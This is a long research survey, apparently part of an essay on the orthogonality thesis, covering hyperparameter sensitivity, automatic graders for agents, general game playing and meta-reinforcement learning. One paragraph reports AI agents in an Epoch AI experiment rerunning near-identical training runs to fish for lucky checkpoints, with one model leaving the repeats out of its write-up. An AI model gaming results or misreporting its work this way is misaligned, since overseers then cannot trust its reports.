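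De Goede and colleagues estimate that a full search of their options would take 381 years on one machine. That covers 120 designs, each with 27 combinations of other settings, and 100 training runs per combination. Most of that time goes to repeated runs, and the search would take about four years with one run per combination or about 19 with five. Engineers would never try everything, but the team knew of no rule for excluding bad designs in advance.

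They also changed the game's rules so that four tiles around a queen were enough to win instead of six, and after 30 moves the player whose queen had fewer tiles around it won. Games became shorter and draws impossible, so each hour of play produced more useful results. But a program trained this way learns an easier objective than the one its designers care about.

### Tuning for each environment

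Even with a good encoding, somebody has to choose the algorithm's settings, called hyperparameters. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) reports that Q-learning had three of them in 1989, DQN had 16 and Agent57, from 2020, had 34. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against the value of one setting at a time. If the curve is fairly flat, almost any value will do.

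Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm depends on separate tuning for each environment:

sensitivity = average score with the best settings for each environment − best average score with one group of settings for all

Suppose settings A score 1.0 in one environment and 0.4 in another, settings B score 0.5 and 0.9, and settings C score 0.8 and 0.7. Tuning each environment separately would pick A for the first and B for the second, for an average of 0.95. The best single choice is C, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.20. Scores are comparable across environments because each environment's scale sets 0 at the 5th percentile of its results and 1 at the 95th.

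Adkins and colleagues tested PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and six variants that rescale some of the numbers it learns from. Rescaling is supposed to let the same settings work in more environments. They tried 625 combinations of four settings in five environments, each with a simulated body such as a swimmer or a hopper, in more than 4.3 million runs.

No variant both improved performance and reduced sensitivity. Three variants rescaled the estimate of how much better an action is than usual. They improved the best performance but also made separate tuning for each environment matter more. For the two from DreamerV3, sensitivity rose by more than performance did. This doesn't refute DreamerV3's success with fixed settings, because its techniques may work better together or on tasks with more varied rewards. But Adkins and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find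 significant sensitivity across the five environments, which were fairly similar.

Tuning can easily use more compute than the final training run, because every trial is a training run. Trying 20 combinations of settings at full length for AlphaZero's chess player would have taken 900,000 TPU-hours, compared with 45,000 for a single run. Developers can avoid tuning by keeping the old settings, and the sensitivity measures how much performance they lose on average by doing so.

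### Environments and graders for language-model agents

A language model already reads and writes text and code, so developers don't have to design a new encoding of inputs and outputs for each task. To train it on a new kind of work, they still need an environment made up of instructions, the files and software the model works with, and a grader that scores the result.

The grader usually has to be automatic. If training took a million attempts and a person spent ten minutes grading each, the grading would take about 83 working years of 2,000 hours. Automatic grading is simple for a program with a thorough set of tests, but for a research plan, someone first has to work out what makes a plan good and how a computer could recognise it.

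The research group Epoch AI ran into this difficulty when it tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that evaluating real work took more effort than most standard benchmarks do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also notes that agents' recent progress has been on research tasks where success is easy to verify. These tests needed each grade only once or a few times, whereas a training environment needs a grader that stays reliable over many thousands of attempts by a system that benefits from the grader's mistakes.

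### AI systems as the engineers

If AI systems could do this work, a new objective would require mostly computation instead of human engineering. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment by Epoch AI on one of the hardest parts, inventing a better training method. The target was a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper describing it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing method.

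Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. People therefore had to check every result, so the work meant to remove the grading problem had the same problem.

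Newer models that were probably trained on the paper also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial version of the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but stopped after several failed experiments. Publishing a method evidently doesn't eliminate the engineering work needed to use it.

Agents do better at more routine work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks of four to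 eight hours required at least one human intervention, and agents did little high-level planning.

These limits may not last. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites estimates that AI systems in 2023 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 4 minutes, and that by early 2026 they succeeded half the time at tasks that take about 12 hours.

### The objective or the state of knowledge

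Much of the engineering in these cases depends on the environment and hardly at all on the objective. Marcus gives the example of a board-game program that has to lose instead of win, which he thought might need retraining from scratch. It might, but for chess a programmer would only have to reverse the sign of the result, keeping the same 119 input planes, 4,672 encoded moves and exploration noise. Moving from chess to shogi took a whole new encoding, even though the aim is still to trap the enemy king.

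The objective matters more where feedback is slow or hard to score. The Hive team changed the winning condition to get results sooner, and a good research plan is harder to score than a won game. By Arbital's standard, some of this difficulty comes from the goal itself, since a person paid to write good research plans would face it too. The rest comes from learning methods that need a million graded attempts, which a person wouldn't need.

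How much engineering a domain needs also depends on how well people already understand it. AlphaZero's designers could draw on years of work on Go programs, while the Hive team had to invent its encodings. If somebody publishes a good encoding for Hive, the next team can copy it, even though the game is as hard as before. A system built to make paperclips for their own sake could use everything people know about steel and factories, but a system with a goal nobody had cared about before would have no such help. In Christiano's race between two projects, the one with the unfamiliar goal would be at a disadvantage until someone did the missing work. That disadvantage would exist because people hadn't yet studied the problem, and it wouldn't be evidence that the goal is harder to combine with intelligence.

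These explanations are difficult to separate using existing systems, because researchers have worked most on objectives that are easy to score. A fairer test would give AI agents an unfamiliar environment, ask them to build a training setup for each of several objectives in it, and compare how much computation they used for each. The results might mostly reflect the agents' mistakes, though, if the agents still struggle to reproduce a published method.

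## Competitions: playing unseen games from their rules

AlphaZero's designers knew which games it would play and could prepare for each. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game its developers have never seen, has a short time to prepare, and plays without human help. The main contest, the International General Game Playing Competition, ran from 2005 to 2016, according to *Regular Games* (2025).

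### The format

The organisers wrote the rules in the Game Description Language (GDL), a logic language developed at Stanford. These lines are adapted, with clearer names, from the description of noughts and crosses that Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, print in full:

```
(init (cell 1 1 blank))

(<= (legal ?player (mark ?row ?column))
    (true (cell ?row ?column blank))
    (true (control ?player)))

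(<= (goal xplayer 100) (line x))
(<= (goal xplayer 0) (line o))
```

The first line makes a corner cell blank at the start. The sign "<=" means "if", and a question mark introduces a variable, so a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. The last two lines give the crosses player 100 points for a line of crosses and nothing for a line of noughts. Only keywords such as "init", "legal" and "goal" have a fixed meaning. Competition organisers scrambled all the other words, so a program couldn't recognise the game by its vocabulary.

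GDL specifies the goal separately from the rules for moving. Swapping the 100s and 0s in both players' goal rules turns noughts and crosses into a game of avoiding lines, and a general player has to accept either version.

Two clocks limit the players. The startclock runs from the arrival of the rules to the start of play, typically ten minutes, and the playclock limits each move. In the earlier formula, E + R + n × c, the startclock limits R, the retraining, and the playclock limits c, the term for each decision. Developers may spend years on the general player, but they can't do any engineering for the particular game. The results therefore measure how much a program can relearn in a fixed time, whereas AlphaZero's results measure how well a program plays after a much larger training run. Because the clocks limit time and not computation, teams with more processors had an advantage.

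### Heuristics derived from the rules

The winners in 2005 and 2006, Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer, built a new formula for each game to judge its positions. Programs of this type usually started from a few generic features, such as the value of pieces and the number of available moves, and worked out which ones mattered in that game. Cluneplayer sampled positions to find stable features and used regression to fit them to a simplified model of the game.

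This is close to what the reply from learning describes, a fixed procedure that produces new heuristics for each objective within minutes. But the heuristics were often poor. Björnsson and Finnsson point out that a search that uses a bad formula will pursue the wrong objective for the whole game.

### CadiaPlayer and random play

Björnsson and Finnsson's program, CadiaPlayer, won the competition in 2007 and 2008 without any formula for judging positions. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many quick games from the current position and favours the moves with the best average results. The search balances moves that look promising against moves it has rarely tried, much as AlphaZero's does, but it has no neural network and finishes each simulated game largely at random.

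The 2007 preliminary rounds included more than 40 types of game. In the second half of these rounds, CadiaPlayer scored over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals all scored well under 70%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) reports that every later winner except the last, WoodStock, used a version of CadiaPlayer's search.

CadiaPlayer thus learned less about each game in advance than the programs it beat. Programs had only minutes to prepare and a single match to play, so it probably made more sense to use computation on choosing each move than on learning beforehand what could be reused.

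Random play can be badly misleading, though. In Breakthrough, two players race their pieces to the far side of a board. Suppose a player advances a piece to a square where the opponent must capture it or lose. A random opponent will usually miss the capture, so the blunder looks like a strong move.

CadiaPlayer's remedy was to learn a heuristic while playing. It recorded each move's average result across all positions, and chose moves in its simulated games with probability proportional to e^(average ÷ 10). A move that averaged 60 points was about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one that averaged 40. Björnsson and Finnsson tested this version against one without the heuristic in 250-game matches, with ten seconds to prepare and ten seconds per move.

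| Game | Score of the version with the learned heuristic |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 89% |
| TCCC, a hybrid of four well-known games | 76% |
| Othello | 59% |
| Quarto | 51% |
| Connect Four | 49% |

The same procedure, which takes little compute, produced a very useful heuristic for Breakthrough and a useless one for Connect Four. It seems to work best in games where a move that is good in one position is usually good in others, as taking a corner is in Othello.

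Simulated games work well when every move brings the end closer, but in some chess-like games the simulated players could shuffle their pieces around for a very long time. Finnsson and Björnsson later reported that combining several learned biases worked well even in chess-like games. CadiaPlayer was "helpless" on complicated puzzles. In 2008 the team tried to generate heuristics for puzzles by relaxation, but shelved them because they were too slow and unreliable across different games.

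### Self-play for arbitrary rules

Neural networks came late to general game playing. One reason, according to *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019), is that simulating games written in GDL is slow, because the language has no built-in arithmetic or loops. Another is that people had to design the network's inputs and outputs for every game, as *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) observes.

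Goldwaser and Thielscher automated the design of the neural network. Their program, Generalised AlphaZero, converts a game's rules into a circuit of 1,000 to 5,000 values and feeds all of them into the network. Each layer is half the size of the one before, down to 50 units, and then a separate branch for each player predicts moves and scores. This works for games with three players, simultaneous moves or shared goals, which AlphaZero couldn't handle. A disadvantage is that the network's structure doesn't reflect which squares are next to each other.

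They compared it with a plain Monte Carlo tree search, giving each two seconds per move. Training ran on one desktop processor and one graphics card.

| Game | Result against plain tree search | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough, 6×6 board | won 49 or 50 games out of 50 | just over 10 hours |
| Pac-Man with two players as ghosts | better, most clearly as the ghosts | 7 hours until learning levelled off |
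| Babel, in which three players build a tower together | never better | 5 hours until learning levelled off |

Ten hours is 60 times the usual ten-minute startclock. In Breakthrough, the program was already winning comfortably after one hour, and Goldwaser and Thielscher thought that faster code and more hardware could cut that hour to ten minutes or less. They also argued that a general system deserves credit for improving when it has more time.

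The value of training varied widely between games. Breakthrough offers about 16 moves per turn and Connect Four just under seven, and plain search struggles with many options. That may explain why the program did better at Breakthrough even though the researchers had tuned its settings on Connect Four. In Babel, three identical copies of the plain search tended to choose matching actions, which happens to help when building a tower together. Neither explanation suggests that some goals are inherently unsuited to learning, and the networks were very small.

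### Language models that write the player

A language model can do some of this preparation by writing code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a game's rules in ordinary English and the records of five games. It wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, computed the next position and scored the result. Automatic tests compared the program with the records, and the model revised its code until every test passed or it had made 500 attempts. A standard tree search then used the program to plan each move, running 1,000 simulations per move.

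The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. Each result comes from 200 matches, and the search went first in half of them. The researchers invented the last four games so that the model could not have read about them.

| Game | Search won | Search lost | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 0 | 189 |
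| Generalised noughts and crosses | 182 | 17 | 0 |
| Quadranto | 166 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of war | 68 | 118 | 16 |

Any player who failed to make a legal move in time forfeited, so the backgammon and chess results mostly show that the language model couldn't follow the rules. The wins at Connect Four and generalised noughts and crosses are better evidence of stronger play.

Gemini also wrote value functions for the search, but these helped in only two of the ten games tested. Lehrach and colleagues also tried amortisation by training a policy for 10 million steps inside the generated code. The search beat this policy in almost every game without hidden information, and each did better in two of the four games with hidden information. Much as with CadiaPlayer, a general search provided most of the playing strength, and game-specific heuristics added little at this scale.

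The work needed to encode the rules varied widely between games. Connect Four took two calls to the language model on average and Hand of war took 144. After 500 calls, the code for gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, still got at least a fifth of the test transitions wrong.

High accuracy did not guarantee good play either. The backgammon code predicted 99.9% of test transitions correctly, yet the search that used it lost more than 90% of its games to the same search with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues' own backgammon figures therefore contradict their description of the two searches as similarly good in every game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a model can pass tests on randomly played games and still not be good enough to plan with.

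### General players against specialists

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to improve both parts of a game-playing program: one search procedure meant for all games and a set of heuristics for each game. The model repeatedly rewrote each part separately, and an automatic process kept the versions that played best. With 50 milliseconds per move and the same heuristics for both searches, the resulting search ranked above a standard AlphaZero-style search in 62% of 19 games it had not been developed on. It also ranked higher in 70% of 360 computer-generated games. When both searches used trained neural networks, the figure was 53%, statistically a tie.

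The general player did much worse against programs built for one game. At medium and full strength, the specialists won nearly every game. Against the specialists' weakest settings, the general player scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that a general search improves on whatever knowledge of a game is available but can't make up for missing knowledge. This is good evidence for the first half of the objection from heuristics, that top performance depends on specialised knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how hard that knowledge is to acquire, because the specialists' advantage includes years of engineering and training.

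AI coding agents can now do some of that engineering. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that the best chess program written by such agents reached a rating of about 2,096, and the median program was rated between 1,400 and 1,700. The top championship for chess programs requires a rating of about 3,000, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*.

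### Language models in game arenas

Language models also play one another in public on Kaggle's Game Arena, which launched in August 2025. They play without tools or extra training. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition with an estimated rating of 1,686 on the human scale.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from early 2026 at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players lie and argue in ordinary language. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth in poker, losing about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first in poker, winning about 47 big blinds per 100 hands, but fourth in chess.

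These models' training data certainly included text about chess and poker, so the arena doesn't test how they play unseen games. The arena comes closer to testing orthogonality at runtime, since changing the instructions immediately gives the same weights a new objective. All the models could switch objectives, but how well they played depended heavily on the game.

Specialized training still makes a large difference. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), a language model called Queen rose from 1,782 to 2,697 rating points over seven rounds of chess training. Its final rating was more than 600 points above the general model Sol and more than 450 above Gemini, but below the dedicated chess program Leela.

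### What the contests leave out

As with chess and Go, people chose nearly all of these games because they are interesting to play. But GDL, with an extension for chance and hidden information, can describe any finite game, as *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (2022) notes. Someone could write a version of Go in which Black wins if a cryptographic hash of the final position is even. Heuristics would be almost useless until the last few moves, and no organiser would want such a game in a tournament. Li and colleagues' generated games depend less on human taste, but the researchers still curated them.

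The players also receive complete rules. Even the language models that wrote their own simulators started from a full description in English. An agent whose goal was to make paperclips would have to learn how steel, factories and customers behave, and the startclock does not include the time needed to learn this.

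## Experiments: learning how to learn a new task

AlphaZero's update rule did not change during training, and nothing the program learned in chess made it learn shogi faster. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the learning process itself. If it works, developers do a large amount of training once to make an agent a fast learner, and the agent then needs much less training for each later objective than it would if it started from scratch.

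### The inner and outer loops

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout, and a robot that learned to cook from scratch in a customer's home would be slow and probably dangerous. Its manufacturer could instead train it in many kitchens and score it on how well it cooks after a short time in each.

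Formally, there is a distribution of tasks, p(T), and each task T has its own rewards, its own transition function, or both. An inner loop adapts to one task. It is a function f that takes the data D collected so far in that task and returns a policy. An outer loop improves the inner loop by adjusting its meta-parameters, θ, to maximise

J(θ) = average over tasks T drawn from p(T) of [ expected total reward in episodes K + 1 to H of task T, using f with meta-parameters θ ]

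H is the number of episodes the agent gets in each task, and the first K of them don't count. If K is zero, the robot has to cook well from the first meal, but if it has a few uncounted episodes, it can learn to use them to open cupboards.

The average is over p(T), so a task that never occurs in the distribution contributes nothing to it, and the outer loop doesn't optimize for that task. The people who choose the distribution therefore decide what the agent will learn quickly. Beck and colleagues point out that meta-learning moves human work from designing learning algorithms to designing training environments.

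### Adapting without changing any weights

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent neural network, which updates a memory called a hidden state at every step. The network receives the current situation, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal for the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over between episodes of one task and resets when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes. After that the weights stay fixed, and any further learning has to happen in the hidden state.

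A machine with two levers shows how this is possible. Suppose one lever pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the good lever is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Let the hidden state be a single number, h, which starts at 0. After each pull,

new h = h + a × (2r − 1)

where a is +1 for the left lever and −1 for the right, and r is 1 if the lever paid and 0 if it didn't. The agent pulls the left lever if h is positive and the right lever if h is negative, and picks at random if h is 0. On a machine where the right lever is the good one, play might go like this:

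| Pull | h before | Lever | Paid? | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | no | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | right | yes | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | right | no | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | right | yes | −2 |

The agent switches after one failure on the left lever, but it stays with the right lever after a failure because it already has evidence in that lever's favour. It picks the good lever 90% of the time on the second pull and 97% on the fourth. Only h changes, while the formula stays fixed. No other rule does better on these machines, and the outer loop has to find weights that make the network behave like this rule. A real network would represent the same information less neatly.

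Duan and colleagues tested harder versions in which each lever's chance of giving a reward was set at random, and small random worlds with 10 states and 5 actions. These are the average total rewards.

| Problem | Random play | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random worlds, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
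| Random worlds, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² did best when there was little time to learn, and fell behind on longer tasks. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the same kind of network matched the best hand-designed method when trained to imitate it. The network could therefore represent a better learning algorithm than the one the outer loop found.

### A starting point from which a few updates are enough

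Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps an ordinary learning algorithm in the inner loop and trains only the weights that it starts from. One round works as follows:

1. For each of several tasks, an agent with the starting weights φ₀ collects some experience.
2. The inner loop takes a step that should increase reward in that task: φ₁ = φ₀ + α × (gradient of the estimated reward at φ₀).
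3. The agent collects more experience in the task with its new weights, φ₁.
4. The outer loop changes φ₀ in the direction that most increases the reward that the agents earn with φ₁, summed over the tasks.

The last step requires calculating how a small change in the starting weights would have affected the agent after its update. Good starting weights can therefore perform badly on every task, as long as one update on a task makes the agent perform well on it.

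Suppose an agent's whole policy is one number, the point where it stops on a line, and its reward is minus the squared distance to a goal. In training, the goal is at 4 or at 10. With a step size α of 0.25, each update halves the distance. The best starting point is 7, midway between them, and two updates from there bring the agent within 0.75 of either goal. If the goal is moved to 100, the agent needs seven updates to get that close. MAML's training doesn't help much with this new goal, but the agent still reaches it because its inner loop is a general algorithm that follows the gradient of whatever reward it receives.

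### Learned update rules

The outer loop can also train the update rule, the procedure that turns experience into new weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained such a rule only in toy environments, yet agents that used it reached non-trivial scores on Atari games.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) greatly scaled up this approach. Its method, DiscoRL, replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for what the agent should do and predict. The agent then adjusts its weights so that its outputs move toward those targets. Some of the predictions have no assigned meaning, so discovery can produce something other than a value function. The discovered predictions carried information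 about events such as large upcoming rewards.

During discovery, a large population of agents learned different games using the same meta-network. The outer loop estimated how well the agents performed after their updates, then worked backward through them to find changes to the meta-network that would have improved the agents' performance.

The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then used it unchanged to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments not used in discovery. For a later rule, Disco103, they added these collections to the discovery set and tested on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban instead. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing rules on several hard benchmarks, and performed well in unfamiliar environments with very different observations and actions. The rules also improved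 as the number and diversity of discovery environments increased.

Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco57 reached its best reported form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34.2 billion in total, and that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 123,000 core-hours. A learned rule replaces only the learning algorithm, so every new agent still has to learn its game. In the published Atari tests, each agent trained for 200 million steps. An RL² agent adapts in a few episodes, but a learned update rule is much closer to ordinary training in both its generality and the amount of training it needs for each objective.

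Gaspard also compared Disco103 with the much older, hand-designed DQN on six games. Each score is the average of five agents after 4 million steps, and higher is better.

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN won four of the six, including Acrobot and LunarLander, the two that are not Atari games. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, because Gaspard's agents were small networks that took a short list of numbers as input, while Oh and colleagues discovered the rule using large networks that learned from images. The result suggests that a learned rule can be specialised to a type of learner and a length of training, as well as to a set of games.

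*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested how well Disco103 adapts when the task changes partway through an agent's training. The most relevant change reversed the sign of the reward, so an agent had to seek what it used to avoid, much like a chess player asked to start losing on purpose. Agents trained with Disco103 recovered almost perfectly, but so did agents trained with A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. The environments were far simpler than chess.

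Luo tested how quickly Disco103 and DQN adapted when the effects of the agent's actions were reversed in a simple catching game. With equal storage for old experience, DQN adapted slightly faster, and its lead grew when both stores were emptied at the moment of the change. Disco103 had at first seemed much faster, but much of that difference came from DQN's larger store of old experience, which it kept learning from after the change.

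### Comparing ways to find algorithms

A learned algorithm can take the form of a neural network, a short formula or code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared ways of learning components of a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. They trained neural networks directly, trained further networks to copy those networks, searched for short formulas that behaved like them, and asked the language model o3-mini to propose code. They trained most of the components on either one simulated robot or four small video games, then tested them in other environments.

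For a component that limits how far a policy moves in one update, the language model's proposals did worst on the training environments and best on new ones. These proposals resembled PPO, the human-designed algorithm the model started from. For a simple weight-update rule, its proposals did best on both the training and new environments. But when the rule had many unusual inputs, its proposals failed badly and only the neural networks worked well.

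The language model needed to test far fewer candidates, so its search took much less compute. However, it needed a good existing algorithm to start from, and its weight-update rules used a learning rate that the researchers had tuned separately for each environment, so each new objective would require more tuning. Goldie and colleagues also ran each search only once because of the compute required, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

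### Rewards outside the training distribution

The two-lever agent learns quickly, but it can fail on a machine unlike those it trained on. On its training machines, a lever that usually paid was always the better one. If the left lever instead pays 60% of the time and the right pays 80%, both usually pay. After some early luck on the left, h tends to keep rising, and the agent may never try the right lever again. It settles permanently on the worse lever about 23% of the time. A slower rule that kept estimating both payout rates and occasionally tried each lever would eventually find the better one.

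Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured this in larger tasks. In one, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on its edge. The researchers trained it on goals in one quarter of the circle and tested it on goals in the others. In another, a simulated running robot had to reach speeds outside the range it had trained on. They scored each agent by

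score = (reward after adapting − reward of an untrained agent) ÷ (reward after training from scratch − reward of an untrained agent)

A score of 1 means the agent ended up as good as one trained from scratch on the new task, and 0 means it was no better than an untrained agent.

| Change of task | MAML | RL², weights fixed | RL², weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in another part of the circle | 0.80 | −0.49 | 0.52 |
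| The same, with reward only near the goal | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Running at an unfamiliar speed | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Running as far as possible instead of at a set speed | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

With fixed weights, RL² was almost useless on the new objectives, and in the first task it was worse than an untrained agent. Retraining its weights restored much of its performance but took far more training than a few episodes. MAML failed completely when agents received reward only near the goal. It kept exploring the part of the circle where goals used to be, so it never received a reward to learn from.

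These four tests changed only the reward and kept the agents' bodies and surroundings the same, so they are direct evidence that learning quickly for some rewards can make an agent slow or helpless for others. However, the networks were small and the training distributions were narrow, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer systems.

The obvious remedy is a broader distribution, but it can require many more training tasks. Beck and colleagues cite a proof of an upper bound on the number needed, which grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the tasks can vary. If ten tasks were enough to cover one kind of variation, covering six independent kinds in the same way would take a million. Tasks with shared structure may need far fewer than the bound. Still, Beck and colleagues suggest that reliable adaptation to unseen tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm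 tasks, may take tens of thousands of training tasks, and its largest training set has 45.

Results on Meta-World have improved since then. *METTA* (2026) describes a method that updates its memory more flexibly than RL² does, and reports success rates up to about 40 percentage points higher than those of other methods on families of tasks held out of training. But *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that entirely new Meta-World environments remained difficult for every method it tested. Training on more diverse environments helped.

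### Signs of broader generalisation

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving, robotics and the control of heating systems. They then gave it 46 new tasks, along with up to 2,500 steps of an expert performing each one. Without any weight changes, it reached 102% of the expert's performance in the driving domain, 100% and 92% in two others, and 78% in a fourth.

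The results are impressive for a system that doesn't retrain, but it had expert behaviour to copy. An agent with a new objective usually has no such expert, so somebody has to train one first. The new tasks also came from the same ten domains as the training tasks. The results are better evidence that one network can recognise and continue many kinds of skilled behaviour than that it can work out a strategy from an unfamiliar reward.

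Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, on games that require trial and error: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model had three attempts at each problem and earned a point for each success, so using an early attempt to gather information could raise its total score. They then tested it on mazes and on Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden sequence. With its weights fixed, it matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, and did far better than the same kind of model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

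The maze result is good evidence of a transferable ability to learn from failed attempts, because mazes are quite unlike the five training games. Mastermind is more similar to them, since Wordle also involves guessing a hidden sequence from feedback. The model had also learned from a huge amount of text beforehand, and any estimate of what it took to make it a fast learner should include that training.

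Neither experiment used objectives as arbitrary as those in the orthogonality thesis. Gaspard came closer by generating games from random neural networks. In each game, half the reward depended on matching a randomly generated strategy and half on a random network's score for the next state. Nobody chose these goals because they were interesting, although Gaspard discarded games in which a standard learner couldn't beat simple repeated actions.

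Gaspard discovered an update rule on 16 of these games, using about 616 GPU-hours. Agents that used it did better than agents with the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, including four new random games and six that people had designed. So experience with meaningless objectives helped with meaningful ones. The reverse also seemed to be true, since Disco103, which was discovered on human-designed games, did about as well on the 16 random games as the rule discovered on them, winning or tying seven. But DQN, a hand-designed algorithm, beat Gaspard's rule on most of the 26 games.

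### Spreading the cost over many objectives

Let M be the cost of the outer loop, N the number of objectives that the agent will later learn, a the cost of adapting to one of them, and R the cost of learning one from scratch. If every objective falls within the training distribution, then

average cost per objective = M ÷ N + a

Meta-training saves more experience than it uses once N exceeds M ÷ (R − a). For example, if Disco57 halved the experience needed for a new game from 200 million steps to 100 million, it would take 342 games to save the 34.2 billion steps used to discover it. N can include other people's objectives. Oh and colleagues released Disco103 for anyone to use, so the objectives of every project that trains an agent with it count toward N.

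Some objectives will fall outside the distribution. Let q be the fraction that fall within it, and assume that the agent tries to adapt to each of the others, notices that it has failed, and then learns from scratch. The average becomes

average cost per objective = M ÷ N + a + (1 − q) × R

Suppose M is 100 million steps, a is 1,000 and R is 100,000.

| Number of objectives | Average cost if all are in the distribution | Average cost if 10% are |
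|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,001,000 | 1,091,000 |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 191,000 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 91,100 |

When all the objectives come from the meta-training distribution, the average amount of training per objective, including meta-training, eventually falls to almost a hundredth of what training from scratch requires. When only 10% do, it never falls more than 9% below training from scratch, however many objectives there are. When only 1% do, meta-training never saves as much training as it uses.

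N can be large even for an agent with a single final goal, because the skills it needs for its subgoals also count. Agents with very different final goals could therefore each spread M over thousands of skills and get most of the benefit of fast learning.

Two agents with the same meta-training can differ in efficiency if the last step toward one agent's goal is outside the distribution. Using the numbers above, suppose each agent also has 100,000 steps of other work to do. The agent with the familiar goal uses 101,000 steps in all. The other fails to adapt and has to start from scratch, so it uses 201,000. That makes it about half as efficient, a large handicap in Christiano's race. This can happen even if the two goals would be equally hard to learn from scratch.

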